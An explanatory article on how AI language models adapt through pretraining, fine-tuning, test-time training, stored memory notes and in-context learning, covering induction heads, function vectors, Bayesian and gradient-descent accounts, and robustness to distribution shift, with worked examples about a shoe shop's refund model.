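# Where adaptation happens in AI systems: pretraining, fine-tuning, in-context learning and robustness to distribution shift

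## Where an AI system can change, and how fast

Adaptation in an AI system is any change in the system's behaviour that results from information it has received, wherever the system stores that change. A system built on a large language model (a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece) can store such changes in several places. Training changes the numbers inside the model. A prompt changes the model's temporary internal state. Notes and standing instructions in files outside the model change what the next prompt contains. These changes take anywhere from seconds to months, and they also vary widely in how long they last and how many people they affect.

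### Weights and the gradient update

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in it that training sets. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion weights, of which 13 billion are used to process any one token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and this model has a vocabulary of 200,000 of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs, for each token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next.

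The weights usually start as random numbers. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text and compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then computes a loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. For every weight, the program works out how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. This collection of slopes is the gradient, and the update moves all the weights a short way downhill:

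θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss on the current batch of text, ∇L for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Practical training methods rescale the gradient before applying it, but the principle is the same.

Each training update changes a model very little. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in unusual detail. The 32-billion-parameter version trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million tokens, or close to 690,000 updates, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006.

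### The prompt and the internal state

Inference is the use of a finished model. The prompt is everything the model receives before it produces an answer, and the user often writes only a small part of it. OpenAI's developer guide to prompt caching lists a hidden system message, tool definitions, the application's own instructions, and the conversation so far with any tool results. The context window limits the combined length of the prompt and the response, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives a limit of up to a million tokens for the company's current flagship models.

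While the model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces intermediate numbers, the activations. Some of them remain useful later. In an attention layer, the network multiplies the activations x for each token by fixed matrices of weights to obtain a key and a value:

k = W_K x and v = W_V x

When a later token arrives, the attention layer compares it with the earlier keys and uses the results to mix the earlier values. This lets the start of a prompt influence the end, and the same mechanism lets a model learn from examples in the prompt. Software keeps the keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache (or attention cache), to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The cache depends on the weights as well as the text, because the weights are used to compute the keys and values.

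The cache is temporary, although it can outlive a single reply. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes by default on GPT-5.6 and later models, or for at least 12 hours at a higher price. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default of five minutes, which restarts with each use. Caching does not transfer learning between conversations. A saved cache applies only to a request that begins with exactly the same tokens, and it avoids processing those tokens again. When the entry expires, the model keeps nothing from the session.

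### What "fixed weights" means at inference

A model with fixed weights computes a fixed function, p = f_θ(x), where θ is the weights, x is the prompt and p is the probabilities for the next token. The same x gives the same p, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The wording of an answer can still vary, because software usually draws tokens at random according to p. Since p depends on all of x, a different prompt can produce very different behaviour from the same weights.

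An online shoe shop might use a language model to decide whether a customer's message qualifies for a refund. With no policy in the prompt, the model's answer reflects whatever its training data made likely. Adding the line "we accept returns within 30 days" to the prompt changes the answers at once, without changing the model's weights.

A model's cached internal state can change its answers substantially even when its weights stay the same. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) reports an experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its base version, which has had only pretraining. The prompt contained a long list of paired records and an instruction to return only the value that matched a given key. Using its own cache, the base version typically restated the question, and it scored 0%. The researchers then gave it the cache that the finished Flash model had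 produced from the records and the instruction, and the base version processed the question with its own unchanged weights. Its accuracy rose to 91.15% with 2,000 tokens of records and instruction, but only to 35.42% with 32,000.

The transplanted cache was computed with another model's weights, so the result does not show the base version learning more from its prompt. Part of the gain may also reflect the form of the answers, because the scoring counted an answer only if it began with the requested value. The experiment does establish that a model's behaviour can change greatly without any change to its own weights.

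*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, notes that telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on its weights. When an assistant seems to remember a customer, it is using text about that customer that the product stored in a separate database. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights behind a product, but they do change when the developer releases a new version.

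### The places of adaptation

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, and it uses a very large and broad dataset. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open 70-billion-parameter model, estimates that pretraining on 15 trillion tokens would take about 90 days on 4,096 graphics processors once the computing environment works properly. Developers sometimes start with weights from an earlier model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes copying the compatible core of such weights and then training on about 12 trillion tokens.

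Fine-tuning continues to train those weights on narrower data. The model may learn by imitating example answers or by reinforcement, in which a scoring rule rates the model's own answers and the updates make high-scoring ones more likely. Ettinger and colleagues spent about nine days fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model for its first release. They trained on examples for 36 hours, testing four learning rates in parallel, and the last reinforcement learning runs took about five days. They later continued the best of those runs for another 21 days. For a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a few hours for imitation and several days for reinforcement learning. A customer can also fine-tune a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while the rest stay frozen. This changes only that customer's copy of the service.

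Test-time training updates some of a model's parameters during use. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) points out that the prompt can supply the training signal, because each token is the correct prediction for the text before it. Some versions apply ordinary gradient updates to an existing model. Others build a network around fast weights, parameters that change quickly within a sequence while the rest do not. Test-time training uses far less data than pretraining. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) compares contexts of 2,000 and 32,000 tokens on models of 1.7 to 27 billion parameters.

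Stored text is the easiest part of an AI system for users to inspect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, starts every session with an empty context window. According to Anthropic, two kinds of file carry knowledge between sessions: instructions that the user writes, and notes that the model writes from the user's corrections. The instructions can cover a project, a user or an organisation, while the notes belong to one code repository. Anthropic says the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes. Twenty-five kilobytes of English prose is about 5,000 tokens, at the average that Sirovatka and colleagues measured for their own tokenizer. A note lasts for months if nobody deletes it, but it affects an answer only when it is in the prompt, and even then the model treats it as context and may not follow it.

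In-context learning is when a model does better on a task because of examples or instructions in the prompt. In the standard form, which *FAAST* (2026) uses as a baseline, the user puts worked examples before the question, and the model processes them in a single forward pass without updating its parameters. According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this ability in 2020.

| Place | What changes | What triggers it | Typical duration and data | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
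|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All the weights | A developer starts a training run | Weeks to months. Ettinger and colleagues: 47 days, 5.5 trillion tokens in the main phase. *Apertus*: about 90 days, 15 trillion tokens | Until a new model replaces it | All users |
| Fine-tuning | All the weights, or a small added set | A developer or customer supplies examples or a scoring rule | Hours to weeks. Ettinger and colleagues: 36 hours of imitation; 5 days of reinforcement learning, later 21 more | Until someone replaces the weights | All users, or one customer's |
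| Test-time training | Fast weights, an adapter or other selected weights | The input arrives | As long as processing takes. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*: 2,000 and 32,000 tokens | Normally until the context ends | One session |
| Stored text and memory | Files, databases, standing instructions | A user, a developer or the model writes a note | Seconds to write. Anthropic: up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of automatic notes per session | Until someone edits or deletes it | A user, a project or an organisation |
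| In-context learning | Activations and the attention cache | Examples or instructions in the prompt | Seconds to minutes. Anthropic: up to a million tokens | Until the text leaves the context window | One session |

The boundaries between these categories are less firm than they look in a table. *Nested Learning* (2025) classes test-time training as a form of in-context learning because what the system learns disappears with the context. That is a fair description of how long the learning lasts, but test-time training still deserves a separate row. A system that updates its parameters during use can go wrong in ways that a system with constant weights cannot, and an operator could choose to save the updated weights.

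### Two loops

Pretraining and in-context learning are closely connected: the slow process produces the fast one. The slow process, or outer loop, searches for weights that make the following sum small across all the training documents:

Σ_t −log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Each term is the loss on one token, given the tokens before it. A document may introduce an invented place name in its first paragraph and use it again ten paragraphs later. To predict the name when it reappears, a network has to carry information forward from the first paragraph, because no fixed store of facts would include it. Trillions of tokens contain a vast number of such cases, so training favours weights that pick up patterns from the text at hand.

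In the inner loop, those weights, θ, determine how each new token x_t changes the internal state S: S_t = g_θ(S_(t−1), x_t). *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes this division for networks with fast weights or similar memory, and deliberately uses the outer loop to improve the inner one. Its method adds questions about the text during the training that follows pretraining, and the gradients from those questions update the slow weights so that they form a more useful memory.

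The inner loop can therefore do only what the outer loop has equipped it to do. Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, states more generally that a choice at one level of a computer system selects from the options that the level above has created. The inner loop does not automatically change the outer loop in return. The shoe shop's staff might correct the model in a thousand conversations, and the next conversation would still begin from the same weights. To keep the corrections, somebody has to store them as text or collect the transcripts for fine-tuning.

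Whether the inner loop counts as learning depends partly on how learning is defined. Transformer reserves the term for updates to the weights. Tan is similarly strict about adaptation, and holds that a single application of a fixed policy cannot adapt because it is over as soon as it happens. At the opposite extreme, *Nested Learning* interprets pretraining as in-context learning, with the entire training corpus as the context. The broad definition is more useful for studying robustness, because a customer who gets the right answer under a new refund policy benefits equally whether or not the weights changed.

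### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data or tasks a system was trained on and those it is used on. Robustness is how much of its performance the system keeps under such a shift. If the shoe shop's model is right on 95% of messages like those in its training data and on 80% of a new kind, the shift has lowered its accuracy by 15 percentage points. Let x be a customer's message and y the correct decision, refund or no refund.

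The inputs may change while the rule stays the same. The shop trained its model on long, polite emails, then launched a phone app where people send six words and a photograph. The app changes P(x), the probability of receiving a given message, but not P(y | x), the probability that a refund is correct for a given message.

The rule linking input to answer may also change. If the shop extends its returns period from 14 days to 30, a message about shoes bought 20 days ago looks the same as it did last month, but the right decision is now yes instead of no. Unlabelled messages can't reveal this, however many there are, so the system needs corrected examples or a statement of the new rule. The problem is easier when the prompt already contains the policy, because the model's task is still to apply whatever policy the prompt states, and only the input has changed.

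A new task is a larger change. If the shop asks the same model to predict which sizes will sell out before Christmas, "refund" and "no refund" are no longer the possible answers. Success depends on whether the model's broad training and the prompt together cover the new request.

Finally, the world may drift. Brands come and go, customers adopt new slang, and the shop changes its policy every few months. Drift can change both the inputs and the rule, and its pace matters as well as its size. Tan describes the pressure on a system as the gap between current conditions and the conditions it was last tuned for. His examples come from systems software, where a learned database index can perform very well on static data but get worse, or need resource-intensive retraining, as new records arrive.

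Whether an input to a language model is out-of-distribution (not drawn from the same source as the training data) also depends on which training phase it is compared with. A six-word message from a phone may be out-of-distribution for the emails used in fine-tuning, yet resemble millions of messages from pretraining.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

A change in accuracy does not show how much a model itself has changed. For that, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

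KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

The sum runs over every possible outcome i. Suppose that before fine-tuning the shop's model gives "refund" a probability of 0.6 for a certain message and "no refund" 0.4. Afterwards it gives 0.9 and 0.1. With the new model as P and the old one as Q, the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

If fine-tuning had not changed the probabilities, both logarithms would be zero, and so would the divergence. In this example both models favour a refund, so a test that counts only the top answer would miss the change. Swapping the models, so that the old one is P, changes the result to 0.311. For a language model, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and researchers average it over many positions in many texts. Fine-tuning can also use the divergence to discourage the model from moving far from a reference version. The reinforcement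 learning runs in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* do this by adding a KL term to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.001.

The KL divergence does not indicate which of two models is better, and its value depends on the text used to compare them. Tao and colleagues found the same dependence with a related symmetric measure. They compared an updated DeepSeek model's predictions when it used its own cache with its predictions when it used its predecessor's cache. As the preceding text grew from 512 to 32,000 tokens, their scaled score rose from 2.87 to 30.62 on the record-lookup task but stayed between 3.04 and 3.64 on ordinary prose.

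## How a model with fixed weights learns from its prompt

In-context learning happens entirely within a language model's ordinary computation. Researchers have traced part of this ability to particular components of the network. They have also proposed descriptions of the whole computation, mainly as statistical inference or as a hidden form of gradient descent. These descriptions matter for robustness because they imply different ways that learning from a prompt can fail.

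### Attention, step by step

Most language models are transformers, networks that alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feedforward layers process each token separately. The network represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and every layer modifies these vectors.

Besides a key and a value, an attention layer computes a query from each token's vector x, using a third fixed matrix of weights: q = W_Q x. It then carries out four steps for each token:

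1. Compare the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results), and it gives each token a score, s_i = k_i · q.
2. Turn the scores into positive proportions that add up to one, using the softmax formula: a_i = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ).
3. Mix the values in those proportions: Σ_i a_i v_i.
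4. Multiply the mixture by another fixed matrix and add the result to the token's vector.

Suppose a shoe shop's prompt includes the words "30 days", and the model is about to complete the sentence "You can return your shoes within". Three earlier tokens, "30", "days" and "shoes", might have scores of 2, 1 and 0. With the attention temperature τ set to 1, the softmax turns these scores into shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The value of "30" dominates the mixture, which can make "30" a more likely next token. Halving τ would raise the share of "30" to 0.87. The original transformer set τ to the square root of the number of entries in a key, as Demir and Doğan (2025) note in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*.

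Researchers usually call the proportions a_i "attention weights", but the model computes them anew for each prompt. Training sets only the matrices. They determine which tokens match each other and what information passes between them. A layer normally applies several sets of matrices in parallel, and each set forms an attention head.

### Induction heads

Suppose an article mentions an invented shoe brand, Vellic Marn, and each word of the name is a single token. When "Vellic" appears again, "Marn" is the obvious prediction. Two attention heads in different layers can make this prediction together. The earlier head copies information from each token to the next, so the vector for "Marn" includes information about "Vellic". Because of that information, the key for "Marn" matches the query from the new "Vellic" in the later head, called an induction head. The induction head therefore puts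 most of its attention on "Marn" and copies it, which makes "Marn" more likely to come next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raise its probability as the next token. Memorised phrases don't help with random tokens, so a head that passes this test is applying a general rule: after A B … A, predict B. The rule can work on text unlike the training data, provided the patterns early in the prompt also hold later.

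Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and the models' ability to use their context improved sharply at the same time. Changes to the architecture that shifted the timing of either event also shifted the other. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads emerge more slowly when the training context is longer.

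Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. A head that matched similar tokens, and not just identical ones, could complete more abstract patterns, such as a translation exercise. The researchers rated their evidence for this hypothesis as causal in small models but only correlational in large ones. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. That difference shows how much the model benefits from more text of any kind, which is not the same as learning a task from a few examples.

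### Function vectors

A prompt might list ten English words with their French translations and end with an eleventh English word. The model cannot copy the answer from the prompt, because the French word doesn't appear there, so some information about the task itself, "translate into French", has to reach the last token. In 2023, two research groups independently found such information in function vectors, also called task vectors. These are compact lists of numbers that researchers can take from a model's activations while it processes examples. When researchers add the vector to the activations for a new word, the model performs the task without any examples in the prompt.

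Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output over many prompts for the same task. They then spoiled the prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer showed the task. Finally, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered:

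score = p(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score had no overlap with the top 2% by induction score, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. However, the two scores were correlated, so switching off induction heads could also remove part of the function-vector mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt therefore switched off induction heads while sparing the best function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on ten-example prompts about as little as switching off random heads did. Switching off function-vector heads while sparing the best induction heads reduced accuracy much more, especially in larger models.

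The results differed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from measuring different abilities. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, fits this explanation. It tested models on predicting artificial token sequences with repeating structure, where induction heads should be most useful. Switching off all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing and severely weakened a 3-billion-parameter model.

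The two mechanisms may also be related in their development. Yin and Steinhardt observed that many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training, but none changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that copying is a step toward the more abstract mechanism. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which may fall between the two. These heads help with tasks based on abstract relations, and their outputs resemble function vectors.

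A function vector is useful only if the later layers can act on it. The vector for "translate into French" contains no dictionary, so the French words have to come from the weights. Part of what looks like learning from examples may therefore be the model selecting a skill it already has.

### The Bayesian account

Bayesian inference makes this idea of selection precise. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every rule it considers possible. It then raises the probabilities of the rules that fit the evidence and lowers the others.

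Take a prompt with the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, followed by the question 3 → ?. Suppose there are only two possible rules: "double the number", with a prior probability of 0.3, and "add one", with 0.7. Assume that an example has a 90% chance of following the true rule and a 1% chance of giving any particular wrong answer. The example 1 → 2 fits both rules, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The example 2 → 4 fits only doubling:

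P(double | examples) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.975

The learner now gives the answer 6 a probability of about 0.88. To get this figure, it averages the predictions of both rules, giving each rule a weight equal to its new probability. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) states the general formula. With D for the examples and r for a possible rule, it is:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, r) p(r | D) dr

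Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that ordinary pretraining can produce in-context learning. A document tends to keep the same subject and style throughout. To predict its later words, a model has to infer the hidden "concept" that connects them to the earlier ones. Worked examples in a prompt also share a concept, the task, and the model infers it in the same way.

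Xie and colleagues tested the theory on a small artificial dataset. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text in sequence, learned from the examples in their prompts. As with large language models, the order of the examples affected the results, and the models sometimes did better with no examples.

Evidence from language models trained on natural text is mixed on whether examples in the prompt do more than identify a familiar task. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reviews two of the main findings. Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that giving the examples random answers did not dramatically reduce performance, which suggests that the models were recognising the task instead of learning it from the examples. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models do start to learn from examples whose answers have been switched. A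 Bayesian account can fit both results, because the prior may favour the familiar task strongly or weakly, but this flexibility makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers specify the prior in advance. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) attempts a more predictive version for large models that covers both examples in the prompt and vectors that researchers add to the activations.

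The Bayesian account has a clear implication for distribution shift. If "triple the number" has a prior probability of zero, no quantity of examples can make the learner adopt it. If the probability is merely small, enough examples can overcome it. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a related result for transformers pretrained on regression problems, in which the task is to predict a number. Their bound on the extra error on new tasks has this form:

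extra error ≤ 4R √((χ² + 1) ε) + 2B

R is a limit on the size of the true average answers, and χ² measures how far the new mix of tasks differs from the pretraining mix. ε measures how far the trained transformer falls short of an ideal Bayesian predictor on the pretraining tasks, and B is the ideal predictor's error on the new tasks. χ² appears only multiplied by ε, so a large enough transformer with enough pretraining data can make the effect of a moderate shift very small. If the new mix includes tasks that were impossible under the pretraining mix, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

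### Gradient descent in the forward pass

A probabilistic description does not explain how the layers compute the answer. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that the forward pass trains a small model inside the large one. The numbers in the examples serve as training data, and the small model exists only in the activations.

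The same examples show how this works. The prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 3. The small model is a straight line through the origin, y = wx, with a starting slope of w = 0. Its loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½ Σ_i (w x_i − y_i)²

The gradient of this loss is Σ_i (w x_i − y_i) x_i, which equals −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10 at w = 0. One gradient step of size 0.2 changes the slope from 0 to 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is the correct slope, and the prediction for 3 is then 2 × 3 = 6.

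An attention layer can reach the same answer without ever computing the slope. Von Oswald and colleagues used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and multiplies each value directly by its score. Let the fixed matrices make each example's input its key and each example's output its value, and let the query be 3. The scores are then 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and with a fixed multiplier of 0.2 the output is

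0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

The two calculations always agree when the starting slope is zero, because they multiply the same numbers in a different order: (η Σ y_i x_i) × x_query = η Σ y_i (x_i × x_query). The step size η, which is 0.2 here, is part of the attention layer's fixed weights.

This last detail makes the learner fragile. Suppose the prompt contains (2, 4) and (4, 8) instead. Both numbers in each pair have doubled, but the rule is still y = 2x, and the right answer for 3 is still 6. The built-in step is now much too large:

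| | Original prompt | Doubled prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | (1, 2), (2, 4) | (2, 4), (4, 8) |
| Σ y_i x_i | 2 + 8 = 10 | 8 + 32 = 40 |
| Slope after one step of 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Answer for 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Step size that would give the right slope | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Further steps of the same size would increase the error. On the doubled prompt, each one triples the error and reverses its sign, so the slope goes from 8 to −16 and then to 56. The examples contain everything needed to find the rule, but the learning method that pretraining built into the weights suits data of a different scale. A system can therefore fail to learn from good examples because its learning method does not fit them.

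Von Oswald and colleagues measured the same kind of failure in trained models. They generated random linear problems with ten examples each and inputs between −1 and 1, and trained a single layer of linear attention to predict the answers. Although nobody programmed gradient descent into the layer, its predictions after training nearly matched those of one gradient descent step with the best step size for these problems. When they widened the range of inputs, the loss of both methods rose steeply and by the same amount. They explain that the step size suited the original range but was too large for the new one.

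Other learned rules, such as ordinary least squares, would give the same answer after the doubling. Least squares divides Σ y_i x_i by Σ x_i², which gives 10/5 = 2 for the original prompt and 40/20 = 2 for the doubled one. Transformers with several layers can also improve on plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that theirs rescaled the inputs between steps, which sped up learning, but the loss still rose outside the training range.

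The softmax changes the problem as well. Its proportions add up to one, so a single head can only average the values it receives. With the keys and values from the example and τ = 1, it would answer about 3.9 on the original prompt and 8.0 on the doubled one. It avoids the extreme answer of 24, but by itself it can't produce 6 from the values 2 and 4. Demir and Doğan consider normalisation of this kind an inherent advantage when the average input shifts, a situation in which linear attention does badly. In their simplified version of softmax attention, the expected error on new problems depends on the temperature as follows:

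error(τ) = a/τ² − b/τ + c

When a and b are positive, the error is smallest at τ = 2a/b. Both a and b depend on the data the model receives in use, so the best temperature changes with the distribution shift. Demir and Doğan also report gains on question answering with GPT-2 and Llama 2 when the examples in the prompt were noisy. Changing the temperature needs no retraining, but choosing a good value requires some knowledge of the shift.

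Language models face a further obstacle, because their prompts do not put each input and its output together in a single token. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer model on inputs and outputs in alternating tokens. The first layer learned to combine neighbouring tokens, and the second appeared to carry out the gradient step. Combining tokens in this way resembles the copying that induction heads rely on, so induction heads and the gradient step could be parts of the same process.

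### Context as a change of weights

The gradient-descent construction depends on special weights and a special form of attention. Dherin and colleagues derived a more general result, which holds for standard attention and for prompts of any kind. They considered an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer whose first operation is multiplication by a matrix W. Let C be the context and x the token that the model is processing. A(C, x) is the attention layer's output for x with the context, and A(x) is its output without the context. The effect of the context on the block's output is then exactly the same as the effect of changing W to W + ΔW and removing the context, where

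ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Here A(x)ᵀ is the vector A(x) written as a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The change ΔW has rank one, meaning that each of its rows is a multiple of A(x)ᵀ. The formula can be checked by multiplying ΔW by A(x), which gives W(A(C, x) − A(x)) because A(x)ᵀA(x) = ‖A(x)‖². Adding W A(x) gives W A(C, x), which is what the feedforward layer receives when the context is present.

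The formula requires A(x) to be nonzero. Standard transformers also have a skip connection that carries the attention output around the feedforward layer, so an exact match requires a second change, to a constant that the block adds at the end. Making both changes in every block extends the equivalence to the whole network. Dherin and colleagues tested this on a ten-layer transformer, and the intermediate outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

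The identity assumes little, because a change in the input to a multiplication can always be rewritten as a change in the multiplier. For example, suppose W is 4 and the attention output is 2 without the context and 3 with it. With the context, the next layer computes 4 × 3 = 12. Without the context, changing W from 4 to 6 gives the same result, since 6 × 2 = 12. The formula also gives an increase of 4 × (3 − 2) × 2 / 2² = 2.

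The identity holds even for a network with random weights or a prompt full of false or irrelevant examples, so it does not show that the model has learned anything useful. The model's actual weights stay the same. The calculated weight change depends on x, so each new token requires a different change, whereas fine-tuning produces a single set of weights for every input.

Dherin and colleagues show that the changes from successive prompt tokens have the form of gradient steps, W_(i+1) = W_i − h∇L_i(W_i), with step size h = 1/‖A(x)‖². But they construct each loss L_i from the change that the new token causes, so unlike the loss in the slope calculation, it does not measure the error on an example. Any sequence of changes has this form if each step can have its own loss.

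Their experiments are further evidence that the implicit changes can amount to learning. In a transformer pretrained for linear regression, the implicit changes lowered the error on new queries in much the same way as real fine-tuning on the same examples, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. In a separate experiment, the researchers looked for a single change that would approximate the context's effect on every query. They fitted it to the exact changes for up to 100 sample queries, and it worked better on other queries as the number of samples grew. This suggests a way to compress a prompt into weights, though the test used a one-block transformer and linear regression.

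### Evidence from real language models

Von Oswald and colleagues trained their transformers only on regression problems, and said they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also stress that a transformer needs specific parameter settings to carry out such an algorithm. Training on ordinary text might never produce those settings.

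Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that showing that some transformer can carry out gradient descent is far from showing that pretrained language models do so. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model from 2023. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices are far less sparse, even if very small entries count as zero. In another model, GPT-J, the ability to learn from examples stayed roughly constant during a stretch of training while the weights kept changing, so it evidently did not depend on one exact setting of the weights.

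Shen and colleagues also question the step size, which in the construction depends on the number of examples. In the slope calculation, if the prompt lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) twice and the step stays the same, the sum rises from 10 to 20, the slope from 2 to 4 and the answer from the correct 6 to 12. To avoid this error, the network would need some way to count the examples and adjust the step.

Shen and colleagues also argue that in-context learning differs from gradient descent because it is sensitive to the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. But when the researchers gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. The probabilities varied much less when they fine-tuned the model on those examples, even with training methods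 whose results depend on order. This is strong evidence against an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but weaker evidence against a gradient-like process that gives some positions in the prompt more influence than others.

The researchers then compared the two kinds of learning on four text classification datasets. They put between one and eight examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt, or fine-tuned the model on the same examples and left them out of the prompt. Accuracy was higher with prompting in most comparisons. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model classified 42% of news articles correctly, and reaching 69% took 512 examples. The model's ten most probable next tokens also differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts that listed the same examples in different orders.

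This comparison has two weaknesses. First, versions of the model fine-tuned with different learning rates or lengths of training also had little overlap in their most probable tokens, so a low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning is not enough to show that the underlying methods differ. Second, the gradient-descent account places the learning in a small model somewhere inside the network. Shen and colleagues tested a few plausible sets of weights for this role, but acknowledge that they could not feasibly search every possible set. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

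Later work has revised the hypothesis in different ways. The full title of *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers "may learn to classify in-context by kernel gradient descent". In this version, the similarity between examples determines how much they influence each other, which would bring the theory closer to the softmax attention of real models. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* treats in-context learning and fine-tuning as distinct learning algorithms and compares how their preferences and internal representations develop in medium-sized models. So far, there is good evidence that small transformers trained on regression literally perform gradient descent, but only weak evidence that language models trained on text do.

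## What pretraining stores in the weights and what it leaves to the prompt

When a customer asks how long they have to return a pair of shoes, a language model can read the answer from a policy in the prompt (in-context learning), or it can give the period that was most common in its training data, which it has stored in its weights (in-weights learning). Either method can lower the loss during pretraining, and the training data largely determine which one the model learns. Much of the evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial data, where researchers can control how often an answer recurs, how long it stays correct and how reliably the prompt supplies it. They can then see which method the model uses.

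### Clustered and rare items

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence contained eight labelled drawings, followed by a ninth for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the labelled drawings, so the model could copy its label from there instead.

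The researchers tested the two strategies separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the model new characters labelled 0 or 1 at random, so that only the prompt could supply the answer. To test in-weights learning, they showed it familiar characters that did not appear in the prompt's examples.

A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effects. In-context learning also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, or when its drawings varied more. Ordinary text has similar properties. A name tends to recur within one article, most words are rare, and many words change meaning with context.

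As long as all characters were equally common, no model was good at both kinds of learning. Chan and colleagues then made some characters much more common than others, using a Zipf distribution:

P(r) ∝ 1 / r^s

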